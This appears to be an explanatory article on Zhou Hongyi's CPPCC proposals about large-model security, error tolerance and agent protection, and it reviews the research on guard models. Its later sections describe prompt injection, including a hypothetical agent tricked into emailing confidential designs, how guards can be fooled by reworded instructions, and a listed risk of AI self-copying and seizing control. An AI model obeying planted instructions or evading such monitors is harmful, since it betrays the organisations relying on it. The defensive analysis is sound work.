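# Zhou Hongyi's CPPCC proposals on large-model security and AI agent risks, 2023–2025

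## Zhou Hongyi, the CPPCC and what he proposed each year

Zhou Hongyi (born 1970) is a Chinese entrepreneur who co-founded the cybersecurity company Qihoo 360 in 2005 and still runs it. He is a member of the National Committee of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC), which advises the Chinese state but cannot make law. Members submit written proposals to the committee's annual session each March, and from 2023 Zhou submitted proposals on artificial intelligence. That year he wanted China to catch up with ChatGPT, the chatbot that the American company OpenAI had released a few months earlier. In 2024 he also asked for security standards for the models behind such chatbots. In 2025 he asked regulators to tolerate some of the models' errors and called for better protection of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by operating other software) in companies and government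 offices.

Qihoo 360 made its name with standalone consumer products such as antivirus programs and a web browser, and now also sells security services to businesses and cities. The Chinese press usually calls it 360 Group. Its listed company is 360 Security Technology, whose annual report, *2024 年年度报告* (2025), names Zhou as the person in charge. By 2023 he had been making proposals for five years, mostly on cybersecurity and current topics in the technology industry. According to China Daily's summary, his 2022 list included a national emergency response system for digital attacks and a "collision test in digital space" that every internet-connected car would have to take before going on sale in China. Zhou therefore advises the state on a market in which his own company sells, and several of the requests below describe products that 360 already had.

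### What happens to a CPPCC proposal

The CPPCC's National Committee meets at the same time as the legislature, the National People's Congress (NPC), and the two meetings are together called the Two Sessions. CPPCC members attend the NPC's session but cannot vote. Their main formal tool is the proposal (*ti'an*, 提案), a written suggestion for government bodies to consider.

Individual members, groups of members, political parties, people's organisations and the CPPCC's special committees can all submit proposals, according to Guizhou CPPCC's *中国人民政治协商会议贵州省委员会提案工作条例* (2024), provincial rules modelled on the national ones. Individuals write most of them. Of the 5,005 proposals that passed screening at the 2026 session, 4,502 came from single members, according to People's Daily (2026).

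Under the Guizhou rules, a review committee or the permanent proposals committee then reads each submission and decides whether to file it, or accept it for formal handling. At the 2026 session, the National Committee had received 5,865 proposals by the evening of 5 March. It filed 5,005, merged 451 into others and downgraded 409 to "opinions and suggestions". A member can therefore truthfully tell a newspaper that he has submitted a proposal before anyone has decided whether to file it.

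A filed proposal then goes to the body responsible for its subject, usually a ministry. The State Council Information Office (2017) reported that departments of the State Council, China's cabinet, led the handling of 3,862 CPPCC proposals in 2016, or 90.9% of the total. The handover happens after the session. In 2025 the session closed on 10 March, and on 25 March Shi Taifeng, a vice-chair of the committee, presided over a meeting on handling that year's proposals (Xinhua, *Meeting on handling proposals from annual session of CPPCC National Committee*, 2025).

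The body responsible for a proposal must answer it in writing but does not have to agree with it. CGTN's *99.9% handled* (2025), an explainer from the state broadcaster's English channel, says every proposal must get a reply, "whether adopted or not". The very high success rates that officials announce therefore show how many proposals were processed, not how many were adopted. Wang Huning, the CPPCC's chairman, said that 99.9% of the 5,091 proposals filed since the 2024 session had been handled, and CGTN (2026) gives the same rate for the 5,061 registered in 2025.

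Figures on what departments did with suggestions and proposals are rarer and less favourable. The State Council Information Office said that in 2016 departments had solved, or planned to solve step by step, 81.9% of the problems that NPC deputies and CPPCC members raised. When they could not solve a problem soon, they explained why and asked for the member's understanding. The departments reported adopting a little over 3,000 ideas from 11,735 NPC suggestions and CPPCC proposals, so at most about a quarter of these documents led to an adopted idea.

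### What is public

The full texts of Zhou's proposals do not appear to be public. The CPPCC's English website, which China Daily produces, carries only summaries of selected proposals. Xinhua's *Authority demands transparency in handling lawmakers' suggestions* (2014) describes a State Council circular telling departments to disclose how they handle proposals, but that concerns the government's side of the process. Zhou's requests are therefore known from press reports, interviews and his company's publicity, nearly all of which date from the days around each March session, before any ministry could have replied.

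Coverage of the proposals is uneven. The best account of the 2023 proposals is Peng (2023), *AI大模型技术攻关需产研协同创新*, a long interview in the China Securities Journal that goes through three of them. ChinaTalk's *AI Proposals at ‘Two Sessions’*, a newsletter roundup, translates the AI part into English. There are shorter English summaries in Ma (2023), *Entrepreneurs' proposals and suggestions for 2023 two sessions*, and Jiemian News' *360 Technology boss calls for better commercial-institutional cooperation in tech*.

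For 2024, China Daily's *Biz leaders offer thoughts on China's future at two sessions* (2024) lists the three subjects of Zhou's proposals, and Lv's *Xiaomi’s Lei Jun, Other Tech Bosses Submit AI Proposals* (2024) attributes a specific claim about model size to the proposals themselves. A post on 360's forum, *《中国日报》等刊发全国政协委员周鸿祎两会采访*, reprints extracts from other newspapers. For 2025, China Daily's *Two sessions* (2025) gives two paragraphs on what Zhou "called for", and Global Times' *‘Using AI to secure AI’ in large language model applications* (2025) is an interview from the sidelines of the session. Neither 2025 article separates the written proposal from what he told reporters.

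### The vocabulary

"Large model" (*da moxing*, 大模型) is the usual Chinese term for an AI model with billions of parameters or more, such as those behind ChatGPT and its Chinese rival DeepSeek. Parameters are the numerical values that training adjusts. A base model is a general large model on which a company builds its own applications. For example, a bank might connect a base model to its knowledge base, meaning its internal documents, so that staff can ask questions about them.

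Yang (2024), in *AI智能体的安全挑战及应对建议*, quotes an international standard that defines an agent, roughly, as an automated entity that senses its environment, responds to it and acts to achieve its goals. Read literally, this definition would include a thermostat, but Zhou uses the term more narrowly. In a May 2025 speech reported in Huanqiu's *2025上合组织论坛* (2025), he described agents as "digital employees" that companies build on large models and that can use all sorts of software tools.

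The word *anquan* (安全) is hard to translate because it covers both security, meaning protection against attackers, and safety, meaning the prevention of harm that a system does by itself. A hacker who steals a company's files through its chatbot is an *anquan* problem, and so is a chatbot that invents a legal rule which an official then applies. On 9 March 2025, China Daily wrote in English that Zhou had focused on the "safety" of large models, while Global Times, covering much the same views on the same day, wrote "security". Chinese specialists have not settled the matter either. *全球人工智能治理与中国方案*, a draft Tsinghua University report on AI governance, expects no early agreement on what makes AI safe and trustworthy. It notes that some divide the risks into those to human survival and ordinary ones, and others into risks from the AI system itself and risks that the system enables. "Security"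 in a translation of Zhou may therefore carry either sense or both, unless the context rules one out.

### The proposals, 2023–2025

| Year | Subject | Main request | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Large models | Pair large technology companies with key research institutions; support several long-term national open-source projects | Peng; ChinaTalk |
| 2023 | Security of cities | Write digital security service centres into local development plans | Peng; Ma |
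| 2023 | Small firms | Develop online software services as a priority industry | Peng; Jiemian News |
| 2024 | Digital security infrastructure | Build it as a public service | China Daily |
| 2024 | Industry-specific models | Build smaller, specialised models into business processes and products | Lv; China Daily |
| 2024 | Security of large models | Draft security standards and evaluate models | 360; China Daily |
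| 2025 | Regulation of large models | Let companies correct ordinary errors ("flexible regulation") | China Daily; Global Times |
| 2025 | Security of base models, knowledge bases and agents | Support leading security companies that use AI models to protect all three | Global Times (interview) |

### 2023: catching up with ChatGPT

Zhou gave his 2023 proposals a slogan, which translates roughly as "up the mountain, down to the sea, and help the small". The mountain referred to advanced science, especially technologies for which China depended on foreign suppliers. The sea referred to digitising traditional industry, and the small were small and micro firms, which he feared would fall behind.

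ChatGPT had passed 100 million monthly users within two months, which Zhou told Peng was because it was a good product that anyone could use. He was more interested in how OpenAI and Microsoft divided the work. In his reading, OpenAI concentrated on research, models and algorithms, while its investor Microsoft supplied engineering, industrial capacity and product expertise. China had both kinds of organisation but kept them apart. His AI proposal therefore first called for pairs of "large technology companies plus key research institutions", a Chinese "Microsoft + OpenAI". The company would turn the institute's research into a product and sell it, and user feedback would help improve the model. The proposal's second request was for state support for several national open-source projects on large models, whose code anyone could use and build on. These projects were to run for the long term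 and draw on outside contributors.

This diagnosis was reasonable, but the proposal lacked detail, at least as the press reported it. Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI required a lot of money. ChinaTalk's roundup includes a report that Microsoft had invested more than $3 billion by 2022 and would put in another $10 billion. The accounts of Zhou's proposal do not mention who would pay for the Chinese partnerships, who would choose them or who would own the results. Other participants in the same Two Sessions made more concrete proposals. Liu Qingfeng, president of the speech-recognition company iFlytek and an NPC deputy, asked for a public computing platform on which research institutes and start-ups could train models. Kou Gang, an academic and CPPCC member, named the two ministries that should issue the policies and the funds that should pay for datasets.

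None of the reported AI requests concerns security, which is odd for the head of a security company. Others were already raising the issue that spring. Qi Xiangdong, who had founded 360 with Zhou and by then ran a rival firm, Qi An Xin, warned that ChatGPT could turn people who cannot read code into hackers. Qi also preferred "human + machine" defences to "defeating AI with AI", a phrase close to the approach Zhou would promote two years later. The full text of Zhou's AI proposal may have covered security, but if so, neither he nor the reporters mentioned it.

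Zhou made a separate proposal on security in cities. He complained that each organisation in a city builds its defences alone, and that many buy security hardware and software but have no money left to run it, so the equipment is underused. He proposed city digital security service centres that would pool data, experts, analysis and capabilities, and give city managers and regulators a single picture of attacks across the city. He wanted provinces, cities, counties and industrial parks to include such centres in their development plans as a way to raise domestic demand and stabilise growth, and he wanted model cases selected for others to copy.

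The argument for this is sound, since a small public office cannot keep its own team of analysts. But a centre that holds security data from every organisation in a city is a very attractive target, a drawback of pooling that Peng does not mention. The commercial interest was also plain, as Zhou described the centres that 360 was already building with cities and said that the market for digital security would grow as more of them opened.

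The proposal for small firms followed the same pattern. Zhou said such firms have "no money, no people, no technology" and cannot digitise the way large companies do. He blamed a shortage of products that suited them. His remedy was software as a service (SaaS), which customers use through a browser or an app without a complicated installation, and he asked the government to cultivate it as a priority industry. According to Peng's article, 360 had opened a SaaS store and had helped a million companies to digitise, but the article gives no source for that figure.

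### 2024: infrastructure and specialised models

One of Zhou's three proposals in 2024 was for public digital security infrastructure. China Daily reports little more than its subject. The proposal seems to continue his earlier requests, since he had asked in 2022 for digital security to count as part of the country's "new infrastructure" and in 2023 for the city centres.

Zhou's 2024 proposal recommended industry-specific models, as he had since the previous summer. In June 2023, China Daily (2023) reported, he listed four problems with the general models then open to the public: they knew too little about particular industries, put company data at risk, produced content that users could not fully trust, and made costs hard to control. According to Lv, the 2024 proposal said that in some specialised fields a model with more than 10 billion parameters is enough and one with more than 100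 billion is unnecessary.

At two bytes per parameter, a common format, a 10-billion-parameter model takes up about 20 gigabytes of memory and fits on one AI chip. A model ten times larger needs about 200 gigabytes, which usually means several chips, and far more computation for each answer. For a factory or a hospital that wants to keep its data on its own machines, the smaller model may be the only affordable one. Zhou also had a national reason. In November 2024 he told Ren and Yang (2024), in *360集团创始人周鸿祎：把握六大应用场景 走专业大模型之路*, that China faced limits on chips and data and should choose a route that suited its strengths. He thought the right route for China was to tie models to particular uses rather than build ever-larger ones.

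In the China Youth Daily extract that 360 reprinted, Zhou said that companies should keep following and catching up on general models while also adapting models to industry. Manufacturing mattered most, he said, because China had the world's most complete supply chains and so the most places to use the models. Lv's report gives no tests or examples to support the 10-billion figure, and it would be a mistake to read it as a general rule. A small model can suit a narrow task with good data, but larger models have tended to do better on work that mixes many subjects or needs long chains of reasoning.

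## What he asked regulators to do: standards, testing and tolerance of errors

Zhou's 2024 security proposal asked China to draft security standards for large models and run security evaluations, so that nobody could misuse or exploit the models. China Daily's *CPPCC member urges focus on AI security* (2024) attributes nothing else to the proposal. Explaining his reasons to the newspaper around the time of the session, Zhou said that AI would eventually influence every sector of society, that it had developed unimaginably fast, and that its technology, content and ethics all posed significant dangers.

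His examples concerned people who use AI to do harm. He said deepfakes (fabricated images, video or audio of real people) would make fraud more targeted and realistic, and that a hostile party could use AI to sabotage a country's political and national security systems. China Daily (2024) reported similar warnings from Zhou that August alongside a real case in which fraudsters impersonated a multinational company's chief financial officer in a video conference and persuaded an employee in Hong Kong to transfer HK$200 million. The employee discovered the fraud only after checking the request with headquarters.

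Standards for large models might not have prevented what happened to the Hong Kong firm. Testing requirements bind companies that offer models to the public and answer to a regulator, but a criminal can download a model with freely available weights and run it on a private computer, with no provider for regulators to test. A rule requiring a second confirmation for large transfers would probably have helped the firm more.

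In a China News Service extract reprinted in 360's forum post, Zhou also said China should take the security of large models seriously early on, to avoid being restricted in future international competition. He does not say in the extract what the restriction would be, but he may have meant foreign rules that keep out insecure Chinese models, or pressure from countries with stronger models.

### What a standard would have to settle

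None of these reports mentions who would test the models, what score a model would need, whether the test would come before or after release, or what would happen to a model that failed. These details matter because a test that companies run on themselves, with no penalty for failing, has little more force than advice.

China's standards committee TC260 had already answered some of these questions in its basic security requirements for generative AI services, published on 29 February 2024, days before Zhou's proposal appeared in the press. In its newsletter *AI Safety in China #12*, Concordia AI expected companies to use the document for the security assessment that a 2023 regulation already required. The provider can do the assessment itself or hire a third party. It must check at least 4,000 samples of the training data, and 96% must comply, so up to 160 of the 4,000 can fail. It must also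 test the model's output on at least 1,000 questions against a list of 10,000 keywords, with a pass rate of 90%.

Zhou's request had some precedent in the existing standard, but that standard dealt mainly with a different danger from the ones he described. Concordia AI judged that the standard's main aims were social stability and content moderation, and the risks it lists include content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination and infringement of individual rights. A model could pass a keyword test and still write a persuasive message for a fraudster, because the message need not contain any forbidden words. An evaluation for misuse would have to measure how much a model helps someone trying to commit fraud or break into a computer. Zhou's stated aim required such a test, though the reports don't show that he described one.

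A draft national standard followed in May 2024. The Chinese central government's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) covers data filtering, intellectual property, personal information and the prevention of harmful output.

Other delegates were more specific about penalties. Fu, a reporter for the Finance Associated Press, described a suggestion to the 2025 session from Li Dongsheng, an NPC deputy and founder of the electronics company TCL. Li wanted providers to label AI-generated content and wanted the rules to define both failure to label and its punishment, though he was willing to postpone the penalties so that companies could prepare. His suggestion is narrower than Zhou's 2024 request, but a ministry could turn it into a rule much more easily.

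### The case for tolerating errors

In 2025 Zhou shifted his focus from preventing harm to the drawbacks of punishing mistakes. The fullest account is a Huanqiu interview from that March, in which he introduces part of the argument as "my proposal this year". The rest of the article gives his recommendations but does not specify whether they appear in the written proposal.

Zhou's argument starts from the claim that hallucination is inherent in large models and that nobody can eliminate it, which is broadly right. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of text, and a false sentence can be just as likely as a true one, especially on subjects that the training data rarely covers. But developers can reduce the error rate by training a model to admit when it does not know and by restricting it to questions that it answers well. Regulators could therefore still require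 a low error rate, even though they could not reasonably require perfection.

Zhou also linked hallucination to creativity. He told Huanqiu that a model that never hallucinated would not be clever, because people find a model clever when it connects things that seem unrelated. He thought this ability was essential to science and called it extremely important for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can handle the full range of intellectual work. In Global Times, he gave the example of a model that imagines new drug molecules or protein structures.

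This step is weaker because it uses "hallucination" for two different things. A chemist treats a new molecule suggested by a model as a candidate and tests it in a laboratory, whereas a user takes a court ruling invented by a chatbot as fact. The *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which TC260 published in September 2024, defines hallucination as untruthful or unreasonable content that a model presents as if it were fact. By this definition, a molecule that the model clearly labels as a guess is not a hallucination, so a regulator could be strict about false statements of fact without restricting drug discovery.

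Third, Zhou argued that technology can correct the errors, and gave retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) as an example. A RAG system searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question, then gives them to the model with the question so that it can write its answer from them. Zhou said the sources can be professional knowledge bases or current information from the internet.

Retrieval helps, particularly with questions that have a definite answer in a known document, but it can fail at each stage. The search may return the wrong passage or an outdated version of the right one, and the model may misread what it receives. Fu's article describes false information spreading through AI-generated content, and a search of the open internet could bring that information into an answer. If retrieval works as well as Zhou suggests, it is also harder to excuse a company that did not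 use it.

Zhou concluded from these premises that regulators should moderately tolerate hallucinations. When a hallucination leads to an ordinary error, he wanted them to give the company a chance to correct itself rather than immediately shut down or remove the product. He thought companies would then innovate more boldly and more of them could repeat DeepSeek's success. According to China Daily's summary, creativity in large-model development should not be restricted "simply for the sake of accuracy".

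The conclusion also depends on regulators shutting down products over ordinary errors, or on companies holding back because they fear this. Both seem plausible in China, where the state supervises online content closely. But the reports of Zhou's request include no example of a product that a regulator removed for this reason, so it is hard to say how large a problem flexible regulation would solve.

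Zhou conceded that hallucination is a very serious problem in medicine, law, finance and other fields that need high accuracy. He also warned that false output could mislead people who make policy, interpret legal provisions or take business decisions. Together these uses cover much of what governments and companies want large models for. The reports do not say whether flexible regulation would apply to them too. He was also inconsistent about what kind of problem hallucination is. Huanqiu reports that he presented it as a security problem of base models, then said it was "not entirely" a matter of AI security.

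### The safe-harbour analogy

Zhou modelled his proposal for flexible regulation on the "safe harbour" principle from the early internet. Under this principle, a platform that hosts users' material, such as a video site, is not liable for an infringing upload if it removes the upload once notified. The rule let platforms grow without checking every file in advance.

The comparison has some merit, because a company whose chatbot answers millions of questions a day cannot check every answer beforehand, just as a video site cannot watch every upload. In both cases the public benefits if the company quickly fixes reported problems, but a company that expects to lose its whole product over one report has a reason to hide mistakes.

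The main difference is that a user makes the video, while the provider's own system makes the chatbot's answer. The provider chose the training data, decided how cautious the model should be and put it on sale, so it has far more control over the answer than a platform has over an upload. Under the safe harbour, an injured person can also still sue the user who uploaded the material, whereas with a chatbot there is often nobody to sue except the provider.

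Correcting a model's errors is also harder. A platform can delete a video, and that removes it unless somebody uploads it again, but a model's false answer is not stored as a file that the company can delete. If the company blocks one wording of the question, the same error may come back when someone phrases it differently.

Finally, the original rule limits a platform's liability to people it has harmed, whereas Zhou's reported request concerns how regulators treat the product. A country could adopt his idea in full and still let injured users claim compensation. The reports do not say whether Zhou wanted users to have that right.

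Suppose a legal-advice chatbot tells a shopkeeper she has 90 days to appeal a fine, when the law allows 60. She appeals on day 75, too late to be heard. A strict regulator might order the company to take the chatbot offline. Under flexible regulation, the regulator would send the company a notice and let the chatbot keep running. The company could add the current statute to the documents the chatbot searches, test it with many different wordings of the deadline question, and report the results to the regulator.

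The second outcome may well be better for future users, who keep a useful service that now gives the right deadline. It does not help the shopkeeper or anyone else who asked the same question before the correction. To protect them, the rule would need a time limit for the repair, a duty to warn people who had received the false answer, and some form of compensation. The regulator would also have to decide whether the error was "ordinary". A single wrong number sounds ordinary, but this one was about law, one of the fields where Zhou calls hallucination very serious.

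### Whether the 2024 and 2025 requests are compatible

Zhou's requests for standards and tests are compatible with his request for leniency if the standard determines which errors deserve it. A company would first have to show that its model meets the standard. It would then get time to fix any later mistake of a kind the standard allows for.

Zhou said something similar in a speech in Tianjin in May 2025. According to 古 (2025), in *2025上合组织论坛*, he wanted tolerance for ordinary errors inherent in the technology, as long as companies kept to a safety "bottom line". He also called for unified technical standards and a regulatory framework that set clear boundaries. He gave the speech more than two months after the session, so it is evidence of how he understood his request rather than of what the proposal contained.

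TC260's 2024 standard already tolerates some errors, since it sets a pass rate of 90%. It also lists inaccuracy as a risk in sensitive areas such as psychological counselling and critical information infrastructure. Regulators could extend this approach by setting strict limits on error for a medical chatbot and loose ones for a tool that suggests advertising slogans.

The proposal does not define an ordinary error. The definition could depend on the field, the amount of harm, the number of people affected or the care the company took beforehand, and these tests give different answers. The mistake about the appeal deadline, for example, is minor if one person saw it but serious if ten thousand did. Without a definition, officials would decide case by case, and companies would have little more certainty than before.

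Fu reported that in early March 2025, as that year's session opened, Zhou's rival Qi Xiangdong wanted mandatory compliance requirements for the security of large models. Qi said that nearly 90% of the servers on which companies and individuals had installed their own copies of DeepSeek had no security measures. A government could follow both men by requiring companies to secure their servers while tolerating some false statements from their models. It would be odd to excuse an unprotected server as a feature of the technology, because the company chose to leave it unprotected.

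### Loss of control and the risk of falling behind

The press accounts of Zhou's proposals from 2023 to 2025 do not mention AI escaping human control. His 2024 examples involve people misusing models, and his 2025 argument about regulation involves models making mistakes. The full texts might mention it, but there is no public evidence that he raised it in a proposal.

Chinese authorities discussed the loss of human control over AI publicly. During the 2024 Two Sessions, the foreign minister, Wang Yi, listed human control among the requirements for safe AI and said that "brakes should be checked before setting off", according to Concordia AI. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) goes further, describing a risk that AI will acquire outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to seize control from humans.

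Zhou did speak about control in 2026, outside the CPPCC. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference that July, he called AI a "new species" that can carry out tasks on its own and described avoiding misuse and loss of control as a global concern, according to 东方财富网's *周鸿祎出席WAIC 2026* (2026). Yicai (2026) reported that in September he told a cybersecurity forum in Tianjin that agents need controls that let people audit, interrupt and block them throughout their working life.

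The Chinese word for loss of control, *shikong* (失控), can describe both a company's agent that deletes the wrong files and an AI that resists its makers. Zhou's September remedy, a block command, is better suited to an agent that has made a mistake than to the AI in TC260's description, which would have reasons to get around it.

Zhou is also reported as saying that the biggest security risk in AI is falling behind, but the source for this wording is poor. Insider Monkey, a stock-market website, attributes it to him without naming an interview, date or proposal in the publicly available part of its article. The article calls Joe Biden a former president, so it dates from 2025 or later. The original report has not been found, so the statement should not be treated as part of a proposal.

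The general idea does fit what he said elsewhere. In March 2024, in the same China Daily report that carried his security proposal, Zhou described AI as a competition between nations. He pointed out that the US Department of Defense was working more closely with OpenAI, which had removed a clause banning military use. He said China had to plan ahead to lead because AI "matters to the country's fate". His 2026 proposals also put growth first. *Framework for AI expansion mooted* (Ma, 2026) describes a plan for the industry that concentrates on inference computing (the computing power for running models, not training them), agent platforms and AI-powered security.

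Many people in Chinese policy circles share the worry. In DigiChina's *Forum* of expert comments on Xi Jinping's message to the Politburo about AI, one contributor thought the leadership probably saw falling behind as an existential threat. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) summarises an essay from a think tank with close ties to the security authorities. The essay lists developing more slowly than other countries among the risks of AI, but it also rejects developing first and governing later.

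If falling behind is a security risk, then removing a promising product also creates a security risk, which makes flexible regulation easier to defend. This reasoning works much less well for the risk of losing control of AI. A country that hurries to stay ahead has less time for testing, and an AI that its developers cannot control is dangerous to them whether or not they built it first. Ding Xuexiang, China's executive vice premier, said at Davos in January 2025 that a driver cannot accelerate with confidence on a highway if the brakes are not under control. Zhou's "bottom line" leaves room for such controls, but he did not say what they should be.

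### What China has adopted

TC260's framework of September 2024 covers much of what Zhou had asked for that March. It proposes a risk-based testing and assessment system. It also calls for the registration of AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities pass a threshold, or that operate in specific industries. However, the framework is guidance, and it gives no figure for the threshold.

The framework also includes an early version of the approach Zhou recommended in 2025. It promises an "inclusive approach" to research and applications, together with timely measures against risks that threaten national security, harm the public interest or infringe people's rights. Zhou asked more specifically that companies have time to fix a product before losing it. The framework is stricter than Zhou was about hallucination. It warns that false output and wrong decisions in areas such as finance,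 energy and medical diagnosis can threaten people's safety and property, and it calls on developers and providers to identify untruthful output by technical means.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed voluntary commitments that include red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). In January 2025 TC260 released a draft map of 24 current and future standards, Concordia AI reported, with plans for new ones on agent safety, risk assessment and loss of control. One planned guide would explain how to build guardrails against loss of control, though it was unclear whether anyone had begun writing it. On 27 March 2025 a technical committee under the industry ministry published its own draft guide, with a target of completing its standards within two to three years.

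Nothing in the dates suggests that Zhou's proposals led to any of this. TC260's first standard was the final version of a draft from October 2023, months before his proposal, and the industry ministry's guide appeared only two days after the CPPCC met to discuss how to handle the 2025 proposals. Officials, companies and other delegates were asking for similar things at the same time.

Flexible regulation has no obvious place in law yet. In March 2025 the NPC's Standing Committee promised only to "strengthen legislative research" on AI, and Concordia AI concluded that a general AI law appeared distant. Regulators could still give companies time to correct errors in practice, but companies could not rely on that the way platforms rely on the safe harbour.

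## What he asked the security industry to do: protecting models, knowledge bases and agents

In March 2025, Zhou also discussed the risks of companies and government offices using large models. He expected many of them to connect specialised models to their internal documents and run those models as agents. He told Global Times that a weakness in the base model, the knowledge base or the agent could then cause "systemic risks in the entire production environment".

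### The three layers

Zhou discussed false output from the base model mainly as hallucination, but attackers can also cause it deliberately. In the May 2025 speech that Huanqiu covered, he added prompt injection to his list of dangers. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that a model will read, such as an email, a web page or a calendar entry. This works because a language model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text, and cannot reliably tell which words come from its user.

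At the second layer, Zhou feared that people would get at confidential documents they had no permission to see. He told Huanqiu that a model that has studied a company's important files will reveal their contents to anyone who asks. How far this is true depends on how the company connects the model to the files. If it trains the model on them, their contents become part of the model's parameters, and the company cannot reliably hide from one user what the model reveals to another. If the model instead searches a separate store of documents, ordinary access control deals with much of the problem, because the search software can check who is asking and return only what that person may open. Zhou's reported example does not clearly distinguish the two cases.

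Agents turn these failures into actions because companies connect them to email, IT and control systems. Zhou said an attack on one could set off a chain of events, from harmful emails to a stopped production line and serious physical damage. In May he added that an agent could cause similar accidents without an attack if its model hallucinated.

A hypothetical pump manufacturer uses an agent to handle emails from suppliers. A criminal breaks into a supplier's mailbox and sends a normal-looking quotation with a hidden instruction in the file. The base model treats the instruction as part of its task and searches the knowledge base for pump designs, which it can reach because the company gave the agent an account that can open everything. The agent then emails the designs to the criminal. If it can also change orders in the factory's planning system, a second hidden instruction could cancel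 a delivery of parts and stop the production line the next morning.

Zhou's analysis is useful here because no single step looks like a break-in. The model followed some text, the knowledge base returned search results and the email program sent a message. But the company could also have prevented the leak cheaply, with two measures that don't require AI. An agent restricted to the files that a purchasing clerk may open would not have found the designs, and requiring a person to approve attachments to new addresses would have stopped the email.

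### Using models to control models

Zhou proposed "using models to control models" (*yi mo zhi mo*, 以模制模), a system that would use a security model to protect all three layers. He argued that traditional security products cannot deal with the new problems, which is partly right. An antivirus program looks for malicious code or suspicious software behaviour, whereas a hidden instruction can be an ordinary sentence. A program that assesses what the sentence is meant to do is more likely to detect it.

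The reports do not explain what the security model would check, but the layers suggest some possibilities. It could scan the base model's input for hidden instructions and its output for false or prohibited statements. At the knowledge base, it could compare each question with the user's job and detect someone extracting a secret file a few lines at a time. Before an agent acts, it could check whether the action follows from the user's request. At the pump company, sending out designs would fail that check because processing a quotation does not require it.

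A later 360 product gives some idea of the arrangement Zhou intended. *360胡振泉发布《大模型安全白皮书》* (Gu, 2025) reports on a November speech by Hu Zhenquan, president of 360 Digital Security Group. Hu described a "large-model guard" that works from outside the model, and protections built into 360's knowledge-base and agent software.

Neither Gu's article nor the accounts of Zhou's proposal give the share of attacks the system catches or its false-alarm rate. False alarms matter because attacks are rare. If an agent reads 1,000 items a day and one is malicious, a guard that wrongly flags 1% of harmless items will produce about ten false alarms for every real attack, and staff may soon start approving everything. The reports also leave open whether a flagged action would be blocked or held for a person to approve, and who would be liable for an attack the guard missed.

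### How well AI detects attacks on agents

Research since the proposal suggests that a guard trained for agents can work well, but that many existing guards do not. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested 15 detectors, which screen what an agent's tools return before the agent reads it. Liu replayed the correct tool calls from two sets of agent tasks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, to get outputs known to be harmless. Liu then planted attacks in the data and replayed the calls. Liu also used BIPIA, a collection of emails, tables and code with injected instructions, and tested two general language models as judges that could see the user's request.

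The table gives the share of attacks that four of these systems caught when Liu set each to raise false alarms on 1% of harmless items.

| System | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Meta's Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B as judge | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

PIGuard scored high on BIPIA because its developers had trained it on 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. A company that bought it for that score would get almost no protection on tasks like AgentDojo's. At its default setting, PIGuard also flagged the harmless message "Password updated", and its false alarms would have stopped 59.8% of AgentDojo's tasks. The Horizon-Labs detector, which its developers trained on agent-style inputs, did best on both sets of agent tasks and raised almost no false alarms.

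*ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested guards that check an agent's next action rather than the text it reads. On 1,220 recorded steps from AgentDojo, 352 of them unsafe, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard caught only 1.7% of the unsafe steps. It caught 85% in a different set, where the user openly made the harmful request. OpenAI's GPT-4o caught every unsafe AgentDojo step, but its accuracy score implies that it also flagged about 62% of the safe ones. The team's own guard, trained for this task, caught 89.5% of the unsafe steps and wrongly flagged about 7% of the safe ones. When this guard sent feedback to the agent instead of ending the task, harmful actions fell by 65% on average and agents completed about 10% more legitimate work under attack.

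The size of the guarding model also seems to matter, at least among general models. In *WebAgentGuard* (2026), a paper on web-browsing agents, a 7-billion-parameter open model caught 3.4% of harmful cases in one test, while GPT-4.1 caught 97.4% in another. The second test contained only attacks, so it could not measure false alarms. Most of the general models in these experiments date from 2024 or early 2025, and current ones would probably do better. However, using a large model to check every step adds cost and delay.

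Attackers can deceive a guard in much the same way as an agent, since the guard is often a language model that reads the same text. They can rewrite a hidden instruction until the guard lets it through. Liu used only fixed attacks from public collections, and therefore treats the catch rates as upper bounds. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise warns of a "false sense of security", because all five benchmarks it compares use template attacks that are not adapted to the agent's task. In related work on chatbots, *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), a test of ten guard models, reports a 57.2% fall in performance on newly written prompts.

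The risk is probably greatest when the guard and the agent use the same base model, since wording that misleads one is likely to mislead the other. Using several different guards helps. *INFUSE* (2026) compared AI and human judgments of whether attacks had succeeded. A single AI judge tended to miss successful attacks and scored 0.53 for agreement with people, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A committee of AI judges scored 0.92. A company can also restrict a guard to answering yes or no, so that an attacker who fools it can get an attack through but cannot command the guard.

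*Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes a system that is cheaper to run, in which two layers of simpler checks decide most cases and an AI judge reviews only 3.1% of the agent's decisions. The system blocked 96.8% of attacks and kept 96.4% of legitimate use working. Results were worse for shopping agents and for agents on the software site GitHub, which often must use information from outside text and so are harder to tell apart from agents under attack.

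Even a 96.8% block rate would not be enough against an attacker who can keep trying. If each attack had an independent 3.2% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed is about 28%. A security model is therefore useful as an extra check, but the pump company would still need to limit what its agent can open and send.

### Support for lead companies, and an alliance

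According to Huanqiu, Zhou recommended two policies to strengthen this defence. He wanted government departments to support companies with complete "security + AI" products if they were lead companies (*lianzhu*, 链主), dominant firms that organise others in their supply chain. These companies would use security models to develop protection for base models, knowledge bases and agents, and build it into AI applications from start to finish. He also wanted lead companies to form an AI security alliance with suppliers, customers, research institutes and the organisations that use the products. Members would share technical results and test products and services, then sell the mature ones more widely.

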